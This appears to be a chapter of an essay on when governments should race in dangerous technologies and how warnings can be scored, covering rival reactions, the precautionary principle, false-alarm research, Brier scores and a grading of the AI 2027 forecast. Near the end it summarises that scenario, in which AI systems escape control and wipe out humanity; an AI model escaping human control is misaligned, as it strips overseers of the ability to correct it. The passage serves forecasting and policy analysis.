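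With these figures, racing is worthwhile only if *q* is above 37.5% when *a* is 0.01, and only if *a* is below 1.5% when *q* is 0.5. Starting from *a* at 0.01 and *q* at 0.5, raising the estimated chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point can therefore change the decision, while the estimated chance that the rival is racing would have to fall by more than twelve points. A government in this position should study its own accident risks at least as carefully as it studies its rival. If *a* is 5%, it should hold back even if it is certain that the rival is racing, because racing can never prevent a loss of more than 40.

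The answer also depends on how much worse a catastrophe would be than defeat. In these figures it is ten times worse. Someone who thinks it only twice as bad would set *D* at 200, and would then race even in the third case, by 20 to 15. So two ministers who agree on every probability can still disagree about whether to race.

### When racing makes the rival race

This rule's most serious fault is that it treats *q* as a fact about the rival, when the government's own choice may change it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think China does not yet seem bent on racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). They want the United States to avoid provoking a race that both countries could lose.

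The effect can be large enough to reverse the decision. Suppose that a rival that races has a 60% chance of winning alone if the government holds back and a 20% chance if the government races, so *s* is still 0.4. If the rival has a 50% chance of racing in either case, the expected loss is 30 when the government holds back and 10 when it races, so racing prevents a loss of 20. But if the government's racing raises the rival's chance of racing to 90%, the expected loss when the government races is 18, so racing prevents a loss of only 12, which is less than the 15 it causes.

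An official who checks the decision two years later could easily miss this. By then the rival probably is racing, so she puts 0.9 into the original rule, gets 36 against 15, and concludes that the government was right to start. She should have used both the 50% chance that the rival would have raced if her government had held back and the 90% chance that it would race if her government raced. Using both gives 12 against 15, so the government should have held back.

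How much one side's racing affects the other has to be judged from evidence. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that arms races do not reliably cause war, and that some apparent races are only two countries modernising in parallel. When that is so, racing changes *q* very little. One test is whether the rival's programme began or grew after one's own. The Soviet hydrogen bomb programme, for example, was under way before Truman's 1950 decision.

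Racing can also increase *a*. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes an earlier model by Armstrong and colleagues in which each competitor can take fewer safety precautions to improve its chance of winning. When one does, the others have more reason to do the same. A government will therefore underestimate the total danger if it estimates the danger of its own programme by assuming its rival's safety standards will stay the same.

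### Would the rival stop too?

The rule for racing also leaves out agreements. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues' *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause. Each state has two thresholds for how bad a catastrophe would have to be for it to pause, one if its rival pauses and one if its rival races.

Two states will both pause if each fears catastrophe enough, and both race if neither does. Sometimes each would pause if it could trust the other to pause, but would otherwise race. Sometimes the leader pauses and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. A government that would pause only if its rival did should put much of its effort into finding out whether it could verify a pause. Even if it knew that the rival was racing, it would not know whether the rival would also prefer to stop.

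Roussel and colleagues conclude that a pause can be in a state's own interest, which is correct within their model if a catastrophe is bad enough. How bad it has to be depends on their assumption that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They base that figure on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disaster. The surveys show that many researchers are worried, but the 15% figure does not follow from them.

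Verification also matters in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which models competing companies that share the risk of a disaster any of them might cause. When the risk is high compared with the profits, each company would prefer to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If they cannot observe one another well, they enter a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the others will give up first.

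People in a technology race may not weigh the danger very carefully. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which players chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended on what the opponent had done and on whether they were ahead or behind. Once the researchers accounted for these factors, the players' general appetite for risk did not significantly predict their later unsafe choices. A game is a poor guide to how governments make decisions, but the result suggests that a warning of falling behind can make people accept dangers they would otherwise refuse.

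### Mistakes that last

Rendall argued in his 2022 paper that people who defended nuclear deterrence as a protection against tyranny had ignored how long each disaster would last. If the Soviet Union had conquered the United States, communist rule might have lasted a few decades, but the effects of a nuclear war could have been permanent. If he is right, *D* should be many times larger than *V*. The comparison is harder for superintelligence, because some writers think the first state to build it could dominate the world indefinitely, while others think spies would soon remove its lead.

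Permanent consequences also affect when to decide. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that making an irreversible choice before better information arrives gives up the chance to act on that information. Flooding a valley to build a dam is permanent, for example. Waiting a year keeps both options open, so it can be better even when building the dam now looks slightly better on average.

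Suppose that the government in the first row of the table can wait a year for satellite photographs that will show for certain whether its rival is racing. If it races at once, it is better off by 5 (20 minus 15) than if it never races. If it waits, there are two possibilities:

- The photographs show that the rival is racing. The government then starts a year late, so *s* is only 0.3. It prevents a loss of 30 at a cost of 15 and gains 15.
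- The photographs show that the rival is not racing. The government does nothing and gains nothing.

Each has a 50% chance, so waiting is worth 7.5 on average, compared with 5 for racing at once. Waiting avoids the risk of running a dangerous race when there is no rival. But if a year's delay would reduce *s* to 0.2, waiting would be worth only 2.5, and the government should start racing immediately.

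The value of waiting for better evidence depends on how soon it will arrive and how quickly the rival could gain an irreversible lead. In 1960, American officials could expect to learn a great deal about Soviet missiles from satellites within a year or two. Western governments that waited for proof of the Soviet biological weapons programme would have waited nearly twenty years.

### Collingridge's dilemma

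Waiting for evidence also makes a technology harder to change, as David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can change a technology easily while it is new, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

Public health scientists warned about leaded petrol in 1925, for example, but according to the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, the industry kept a virtual monopoly on research into the subject until the 1970s. By then manufacturers had designed engines and refineries around leaded fuel. Governments could have stopped its use cheaply in 1925 if they had acted on weak evidence, but by the time they had strong evidence fifty years later, the problem was much more expensive to fix.

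Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct. He advised choosing technologies whose faults show up early and whose users can switch to something else at a reasonable cost. In a weapons race, a government might finish designing a new missile but delay building the factories, because their workers and managers would later lobby to keep them open.

Arrow, Fisher and Henry's argument, which seems to favour waiting, is compatible with Collingridge's, which seems to favour acting early. A government that delays a new technology can usually still introduce it later, but if it lets the technology spread while delaying the controls, it may lose the chance to impose them. Anyone who advises a government to "wait for more evidence" should therefore specify whether the technology would be held back in the meantime.

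### The precautionary principle

Governments have tried to turn such ideas into law through the precautionary principle. According to the 1992 Rio Declaration, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental harm. This rules out only one excuse for doing nothing. It does not establish how much evidence is enough or how much a government should spend.

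David Gee, who wrote the European Environment Agency's chapter, dislikes the triple negatives in the Rio version of the precautionary principle. The agency's definition calls for "an appropriate strength of scientific evidence" and requires governments to consider the pros and cons of both action and inaction, including who bears them. This makes the principle more sensible but less distinctive, because someone who weighs all the pros and cons is doing something close to applying the threshold rule, without giving a number for the threshold.

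The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that stronger versions of the precautionary principle contradict themselves. If a government must avoid any course that *might* lead to disaster, even on speculative evidence, the principle forbids both action and inaction, because each nearly always carries some such risk. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks. The problem is especially clear in a technology race, where racing might cause a catastrophe, holding back might let a dangerous rival win, and supporters of either policy can present theirs as the cautious one. When the American military put "a premium on being safe" in its 1949 estimate of the Soviet bomb, it meant guarding against a rival, while Oppenheimer's committee was cautious about the weapon itself.

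The philosopher Daniel Steel replied to this objection in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He argued that people applying the principle must specify how much evidence they require, how serious the harm must be, and which precaution they propose. The version of the principle that supports the precaution must not also forbid it. If several precautions pass this consistency test, people should choose the one with the lowest cost and the fewest side effects.

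Suppose a government has good tests showing that a new warhead can explode in a fire, but its only evidence of a rival programme is a boast in a speech. If a conceivable danger is enough to justify a precaution, the precautionary principle forbids both building the warhead and holding back, so this version fails Steel's test. If the government requires physical evidence of danger, the principle forbids building the warhead and allows holding back. If the tests had been reassuring and spy photographs had shown signs of a rival programme, the same standard would have forbidden holding back and allowed building the warhead.

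Steel's test is less useful when there is good evidence for both dangers. The government can look for a precaution that reduces one danger without adding much to the other, as dispersing bombers would have done in the missile gap. If no such precaution exists, the government has to compare the two dangers by their size and probability, and so return to something like the rule for racing. The principle helps most when nobody can credibly estimate *q* or *a* but people can still agree on what counts as decent evidence.

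### How good is this particular warning?

An estimate of *q* or *a* usually begins with somebody's warning, so much depends on how reliable the warning is. Suppose a minister puts the chance that the rival is racing at 20%, and then an agent reports that it is. If such a report is four times as likely when the rival is racing as when it is not, her estimate should rise to 50%. With the earlier figures, racing would then prevent a loss of 20 and cause a loss of 15, so she should race. If the report is only twice as likely, her estimate should rise to 33%. Racing would then prevent a loss of about 13 and still cause a loss of 15, so she should hold back.

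Mazur's signs, such as whether a warning comes from a recognised research institution, give her a rough start, but she can learn more by examining the warning itself. She can look for a stated *mechanism*, an account of how the harm would happen, because other people can check its steps. In the invented case of the hydrogen ferry, the engineer blamed valves that leak in cold weather, and her board could have chilled a valve and measured the leak in an afternoon. Similarly, Roland Inlow could test the claim that the Soviets would soon have 500 missiles by working out how many construction workers they would need.

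A warning can be true even when no one can explain the mechanism behind the harm. Gee notes that whether a mechanism seems plausible depends on the knowledge of the day. After more than forty years of research, scientists still could not fully explain why tobacco smoke gives some smokers cancer and not others, but people could already prevent the harm by not smoking. A missing mechanism is a good reason to ask for other evidence, such as a count of illnesses or accidents.

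The minister should also ask whether anyone has confirmed the warning independently. Suppose an agent is twice as likely to report that the rival is racing if it really is. Two independent reports then have a combined likelihood ratio of 4, which raises her estimate from 20% to 50%. If the second agent merely read the first one's report, the ratio is still 2 and she should stay at 33%. This can be hard to spot in intelligence files, because the same rumour may arrive from several countries under different names.

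Most people who give warnings have interests at stake, and so do most of their critics. The European Environment Agency describes how companies "manufactured" doubt about tobacco, lead, asbestos and other hazards. According to Gee, the companies feared the economic costs of early action and often tried to control the research. People who give warnings can also have something to gain, as the American Air Force did when it warned of a missile gap.

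Both sides of the argument about superintelligence show the same problem. The paper by Roussel and colleagues has seven authors, two of whom are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it is safe. The paper cites a critic of that proposal, the American Enterprise Institute, which warned that a moratorium by one country would help China. The critic's evidence included an announcement by the head of the Chinese company Alibaba of a plan to build superintelligence. The heads of technology companies often have reasons to sound ambitious, as Khrushchev did when he boasted about his missiles.

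A claim is weaker evidence when the person making it has an interest in it, but it may still be true. If the minister can check the data, she can judge the claim by them, whatever the person's motives. She should give more weight to people who speak against their own interests, such as an Air Force general who says the Soviet force is small.

*Access* to the facts matters in two ways. Someone who has seen the factory usually knows more than someone who has only read about it. But when a critic says there is no evidence of danger, the reason may be that few people have looked for it or been able to, and the lack of evidence is then only weak evidence that the danger does not exist. Gee reports that of €28.5 billion in European public research funding for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology over two decades, only about 3% went to studying possible hazards. In the United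 States, 26 academics complained that they could not do proper research on genetically modified seeds because the companies that owned the seeds restricted access.

Finally, the minister can ask the person giving the warning what would change his mind. An analyst who fears a missile gap might reply that he would halve his estimate if a search of every suspected launch site found that only one was real. The minister then knows what to look for, and she learns that his belief depends on evidence. If he replies that an empty site would only prove how well the Soviets hide their missiles, nothing she finds could count against his estimate, and she has less reason to trust his confidence. She should put the same question to a critic who thinks the danger is imaginary.

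### Do people stop listening?

If false alarms make people ignore later warnings, each one does more harm than the wasted hour in Roulston and Smith's calculation. Tornado warnings are a useful test because American forecasters issue many of them and about three quarters are false. The proportion also varies by area, so researchers can compare places with more and fewer false alarms.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter compared deaths and injuries in tornadoes from 1986 onwards. In areas where the proportion of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. Casualties are the outcome that matters most, but these figures do not show what the victims did when they heard the warning.

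For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed people within a month of a tornado warning. Those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter or otherwise protected themselves. The odds of taking any action were roughly 18% lower for every extra ten percentage points of false alarms. Yet people had little idea of the real proportion. Asked how frequent false alarms were on a scale from 1 to 10, almost two thirds answered 1 or 2, and their answers did not predict whether they had acted. People may react to false alarms without keeping count of them, or these counties may differ in some other way. Trainor and colleagues urged readers to be very cautious about the result.

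A later study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and did not find the effect. The actual proportion of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people said they had taken protective action. People who *thought* false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted.

The people surveyed also did not seem to resent false alarms much. About 58% agreed that after a false alarm they were more likely to listen to future warnings and follow the directions, while 38% agreed that they were more likely to second-guess future warnings. They mostly felt relieved and grateful when a warning turned out to be false.

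This study is weaker evidence against the effect than its size suggests. On average, about 87% of the warnings in these people's counties had been false, and nearly a third of the people lived in counties where every warning had been false. An effect is hard to detect when most of the areas compared have so many false alarms. People's stated intentions are also a poor guide to what they do when a siren sounds. Frequent false alarms probably reduce the response to warnings somewhat, but the evidence is mixed, and people, unlike the villagers, do not simply stop listening after the second or third one.

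Roulston and Smith calculated that if people do respond less, the best threshold for issuing a warning is higher than *C/L*, because warning less often makes each warning more believable. In their simplest model, every forecast probability is equally common, and the share of people who obey a warning equals the threshold for issuing it. The best threshold is then about 58%, even if the precaution costs almost nothing. The British weather service used a similar threshold, 60%, for its early warnings of severe weather.

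But this is a poor argument for keeping quiet about rare disasters. In a more realistic version of the model, high probabilities are uncommon, and raising the threshold reduces losses by less than 5% if people are very intolerant of false alarms. A forecaster who waits until she is 60% sure of a rare event will hardly ever warn anyone. Someone who fears that a weapons race will lead to war has the same problem. He is very unlikely to be 60% sure in any particular year, and if he ever is, it may be too late.

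Forecasters can state the probability of a tornado instead of raising the threshold for issuing a warning. Ugarov (2023) estimated that tornado warnings with probabilities would reduce deaths. People would probably spend more total time sheltering, but the cost of that time would fall because they would make better decisions about when to shelter. These estimates come from a model, and some listeners may take a 20% chance to mean that no tornado is coming.

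It also helps to explain a false alarm afterwards. Mackie's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note for people who run warning systems, says that people who understand why an alarm was false will usually respond just as well to the next one, though repeated false alarms can be more damaging. Nautilus reports that a warning siren in the town of Carnation has repeatedly gone off by mistake. One resident said that if it had sounded that day, she would probably have waited to find out whether it was real.

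American intelligence explained the missile gap well in its September 1961 estimate, but the estimate was secret, so the voters who had worried about the gap could not read it.

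## How can a warning be recorded so that it can be judged fairly later?

The September 1961 estimate of Soviet missiles is easy to check, because it gave a number of launchers and a date. Hans Morgenthau's warning that the world was moving towards nuclear war gave no date, so nobody can ever mark it wrong. People who want a fair hearing from later judges should write down five things when they give a warning:

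- the event, defined so clearly that two strangers would agree on whether it had happened
- the date by which it should happen
- its probability, as a number
- the policy that the forecast assumes
- the early signs that should appear if the warning is right

The engineer in the invented ferry case did quite well by this standard, because she gave her board an event, a period, a probability and a reason. She could also have defined a "serious" fire as one that injured somebody or stopped the ferry for a day. She could have added that her 10% estimate assumed a January launch with the existing valves, and that she expected those valves to leak in a cold-weather test.

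Warnings of falling behind need the same details. The American estimate of December 1957 that the Soviets *could* have 500 long-range missiles by mid-1961 gives an event and a date, but "could" might mean a 5% chance or an 80% one.

A precise warning is more likely than a vague one to be wrong in some detail. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a forecaster, says that vague claims are more likely to be true but that offering specific hypotheses is still valuable. If a warning has ten independent details and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. A fair judge should therefore score each detail separately and not reject the whole warning because one was wrong.

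### The Brier score

Once a warning has a probability, anyone can score it. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

> Brier score = (forecast − result)²

Lower Brier scores are better. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded forecasts, includes one that gave a 60% chance that a particular series of AI models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, in 2025. That didn't happen, so the forecast scores 0.36. The collection also includes Elon Musk's claim that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". The grader called this mostly false but difficult to evaluate, because AI is much better at some tasks than at others. Musk's claim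 can't have a Brier score because it doesn't give a clearly defined event or a numerical probability.

The score can also compare the warner who gave a disaster a 30% chance with the sceptic who gave it 1%.

| | Warner (0.30) | Sceptic (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Score if there is no disaster | 0.09 | 0.0001 |
| Score if there is a disaster | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Average score if the true risk is 0.10 | 0.130 | 0.098 |

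The warner's average of 0.130 is 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.49. If the true risk was 10%, both were wrong, but the sceptic was closer and so has the better average. Someone who said 10% would do better than either, with an average of 0.09. People who want a good score should therefore say what they believe, and those who exaggerate a danger to get attention will score worse on average.

But these averages appear only over many forecasts. On a single forecast, the sceptic scores better whenever there is no disaster, even if the warner's figure was closer to the true risk, as it is when that risk is 20%.

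| Number of independent forecasts | Chance that the sceptic scores better if the true risk is 10% | Chance that the sceptic scores better if the true risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% |
| 10 | 74% | 38% |
| 100 | 96% | 13% |

Even after ten forecasts, the worse of two forecasters has a good chance of being ahead. A weather service can collect a hundred forecasts in a few months, but nobody can do that for nuclear war.

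The Brier score is also poor at separating very small probabilities. If the true risk is 1%, someone who says 0.1% will on average score less than 0.0001 worse than someone who says 1%. Yet the difference between 0.1% and 1% can reverse a decision. Under the earlier rule for racing, with the same invented figures and a 30% chance that the rival is racing, a government should race if racing adds a 0.1% chance of catastrophe (12 against 6) and hold back if it adds 1% (12 against 15).

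### One hit is not a track record

A correct prediction of an unusual event can be a sign of poor judgment. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) studied professional forecasts of interest rates and inflation from the Wall Street Journal. Denrell (2013) explains in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that the analyst who correctly predicted the most extreme events, six in all, also had the worst overall record. His forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

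Denrell also describes Sung Won Sohn, who made the most accurate forecasts in the last period of the data. Sohn was one of the few to predict high inflation, and he credited an intuition from visiting a Californian maker of $250 jeans that could not keep up with demand. In the two periods before that, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains this pattern. Extreme events are rare, so people who consider all the evidence seldom predict them. Those who overreact to a single sign predict them often and are sometimes right.

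Suppose there are 80 careful analysts and 20 excitable ones. Each careful analyst has a 10% chance of predicting a crash in a year when one is coming, and a 1% chance in any other year. Each excitable analyst predicts a crash half the time, whatever the evidence. When a crash comes, about 8 careful analysts and 10 excitable ones will have predicted it. So about 56% of the analysts who got it right are excitable, although only 20% of all the analysts are. Among those who correctly predict two crashes, about 86% are excitable.

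A complete record of an analyst's warnings can help show whether she is careful or excitable. If she predicted the one crash in ten years and raised no alarm in the other nine, she is almost certainly careful, because an excitable analyst would hardly ever stay quiet for that long. A newspaper that praises her only for predicting the crash leaves out the nine quiet years, which are the best evidence of her skill.

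Daily Speculations, an investment blog, objected that Denrell and Fang had used only three years of market data, from mid-2002 to mid-2005. The criticism is fair, though their two laboratory experiments supported the same conclusion. Average accuracy is also not the only thing that matters in a warning, because some false alarms are still worth raising.

### If the bet had started in another year

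In 1980 the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich made a bet that met most of the requirements for a judgeable forecast. Ehrlich thought that a growing population would make raw materials scarcer and more expensive, and Simon thought they would become cheaper. Ehrlich chose five metals (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten), and they agreed to compare the inflation-adjusted price of a $1,000 basket after ten years. The bet would be void if the United States was at war on 24 September 1990, a much clearer exception than Bertrand Russell's "something quite unforeseeable". By 1990 the basket was 36% cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

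Many people took this as proof that resources were not running out. In *Luck or skill*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) checked how the same bet between the two men would have turned out in other years. Ehrlich would have won in 61.6% of the 99 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008, and in 59.5% of the 84 periods of 25 years. The 1980s were among the 15 worst ten-year periods for his side.

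These percentages look more precise than they are because the periods overlap. A bet from 1950 to 1960 shares nine of its ten years with one from 1951 to 1961, so the 99 bets contain only about ten separate decades of evidence.

The winner also depends on how one measures the price. HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight*, which takes Simon's side, divided the price of the metals by the hourly pay of American blue-collar workers. On that measure, Simon would have won 54.2% of 110 ten-year bets. Excluding years when the United States was at war raised his share to 69.9% of 73 bets. But the paper counted undeclared wars as wars, a choice made decades later, so even a carefully written exception left room for argument.

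The hours of work needed to buy the basket fell by 87.2% from 1900 to 2019. That is better evidence for Simon's long-run view than the ten years he happened to bet on, though it depends on comparing prices with wages.

Metal prices are also only an indirect measure of what the two men disagreed about. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a long list of new bets. According to *Truth Serum*, he refused them all because he thought they didn't really measure human well-being. He may have been right, but metal prices don't measure it directly either.

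### The branch not taken

Most warnings about technology races are conditional, because they say what will happen if a government races. Suppose Eva tells her government that the chance of war is 20% if it races and 5% if it holds back, while Hugo says it is 20% either way. The government races. Both forecasters then get a Brier score of 0.04 if there is no war and 0.64 if there is, even though Eva thinks racing quadruples the danger and Hugo thinks it makes no difference.

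Forecasters usually void a conditional forecast if its condition is not met. They would therefore never score Eva's 5%, and she could have written 0% or 90% without penalty. The Franck committee's claim that a surprise attack on Japan would bring on an arms race has the same problem.

A long list of similar cases would not fully solve this, even if some governments raced and others held back. Governments are more likely to race when they already face a hostile rival, so wars would be more common after races even if racing did no harm, just as patients in intensive care die more often than patients on ordinary wards. Choosing at random which governments race would remove this difficulty, but no government would agree to it.

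*Early signs* can test some of the reasoning on the branch that a government takes. Suppose Eva thinks racing is dangerous because officials will skip safety tests. She gives this an 80% chance of happening within a year, and Hugo gives it 30%. If officials do skip tests, Eva scores 0.04 and Hugo 0.49. This confirms one step of her argument while the government can still change course, though it does not show that war has become more likely. The American experts who forecast the number of Soviet missile tests in 1959 had given a useful early sign, and the low total should have made the government doubt the missile gap sooner.

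A sign is useful only if the two sides agree about what it would show. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people who expect human-level AI to take longer may still expect equally fast progress on standard tests, or *benchmarks*, because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards it. Two people who disagree about when human-level AI will arrive could therefore forecast the same scores, and the results would not show which of them is right.

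Blind review helps people judge the quality of the reasoning behind a decision. On the day of the decision, a clerk seals a file of every document the decision-maker had. Years later, reviewers who do not know the outcome read the file, estimate the risk, and say what they would have done. For example, they could read the files of the two ministers who approved identical warhead stores, with nothing to show whose store exploded.

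The clerk has to close the file on the day of the warning, because someone who assembles it after a disaster will probably keep the evidence that pointed to the disaster and leave out the rest. Reviewers also need files about dangers that never came, or they will guess that every file ends badly. Hiding the outcome from reviewers hardly works for famous cases such as the Cuban missile crisis, because nearly everyone knows how they ended. The experiments on hindsight showed that asking reviewers to ignore the outcome is a poor substitute for hiding it.

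Finally, both those who give a warning and those who overrule it should record their reasons. York could test the advice of Oppenheimer's committee 25 years later because its members had written down why they opposed the hydrogen bomb. Historians know much less about how Truman weighed their arguments. A written record also shows when someone was right for the wrong reason. It should include what evidence would have changed each side's mind, and neither side should be able to censor the record or release only the parts that flatter it.

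### Grading *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a dated scenario that the group called its "best guess". In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain races against Chinese and American competitors and uses AI to speed up its own research. The company automates programming and reaches superintelligence during 2027. The story has two endings. In one, the race continues, and AI systems escape control and wipe out humanity. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control.

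The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, already had a reputation as a forecaster. *Introducing AI 2027* says of his 2021 essay about the next five years of AI that "He got it all right", then lists some exceptions. For example, he expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. An essay with many predictions is much better evidence than one lucky guess, but it is still only one essay, and people remember it partly because it did well.

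In February 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gives each numerical prediction a "pace", where 1 means progress kept to the scenario's schedule and 0.5 means it was half as fast.

| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
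| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Date when the leading company was worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace when averaged by category. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the authors used this method to stop that subject from dominating. A plain average of all 15 would have given 75%. Choosing the less flattering figure makes their grading more believable, but an outsider with no reputation at stake would be a better judge.

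They also had to decide what they had predicted. One measure was the length of programming task, in human working time, that AI could complete 80% of the time. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of their 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph they had published, which contained an error. A strict judge would use the graph, since that is what readers saw. The AI Futures Project explained to a reader that another prediction, about how much AI speeds up AI research, scored badly largely because the authors later decided they had set the starting point too high.

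The authors thought most of their predictions without numbers were on schedule, but these were harder to grade. For example, they had written that developers "frequently" updated their models to newer versions. One reader complained that they had never defined "frequently" and said he had imagined something like daily or weekly retraining.

If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the step from automated programming to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. The forecasters also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Their forecasts then moved earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August they added new methods, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the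 most weight to how much AI speeds up research. Forecasters should revise their forecasts when the evidence changes, but a later judge needs to score every dated version, because otherwise admirers can quote whichever one came closest.

None of this measures the danger. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* comments on the scenario's passages about whether AI systems would really share the goals their developers intended, but does not give them a numerical score. A reader pointed out in a comment that nobody can grade a claim that a model is safe in this sense until something goes badly wrong.

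Suppose someone gives superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. The combined risk is 2%. Rapid progress then persuades her to raise the 20% to 40%, which doubles the combined risk to 4%. She is right to worry more, but the 10% has not changed, because fast progress is about as likely whether superintelligence would be dangerous or safe. Many critics of *AI 2027* dispute the 10%. Neither correct forecasts of revenue and test scores nor slow progress would show whether those critics are right.

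Critics' forecasts need the same treatment. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) calls the scenario "way off" and offers opposing predictions for the end of 2027, which is a fair way to disagree. But it predicts that "nothing particularly scary happens" and that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". Two honest judges could easily disagree about whether either prediction came true. It would be easier to score a forecast that no AI system will cause more than a hundred deaths before 2028.

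### For and against slowing down

Only some of the claims made in arguments about whether to slow the AI race could ever be scored as right or wrong. In their 2026 paper, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung urge the United States to show restraint and avoid provoking a race with China. Another 2026 paper cites a warning from the American Enterprise Institute against slowing down alone.

| Claim | Could anyone score it? |
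|---|---|
| *For restraint:* China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. | Yes, if the authors say what a Chinese sprint would look like, though secrecy could delay the answer. |
| *For restraint:* an American sprint could provoke a Chinese one. | Only in part. If America sprints, judges can see whether China follows, but not whether it would have sprinted anyway. |
| *For restraint:* both countries could lose the race. | No. "Could" is compatible with any outcome. |
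| *Against slowing:* a moratorium by one country would help China. | Only if a country other than China adopts one, and only after someone defines "help". |
| *Against slowing:* the head of Alibaba has announced a plan to build superintelligence. | Yes, but this confirms only the announcement. Whether Alibaba succeeds needs a date and a definition. |

Both sides could make their warnings easier to judge with a little work. Supporters of restraint could give a probability that the Chinese government will announce a national superintelligence project by the end of 2028 if the United States has not started one. Opponents of a moratorium could give a probability that, if the United States alone stops training larger models for a year, the best Chinese model will beat the best American one on three named tests by the end of that year. If the United States never stops, the second forecast is void,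 but opponents could still forecast how far apart the two countries' models will be on those tests next year. That gap matters because a moratorium would help China much less if its companies were several years behind.
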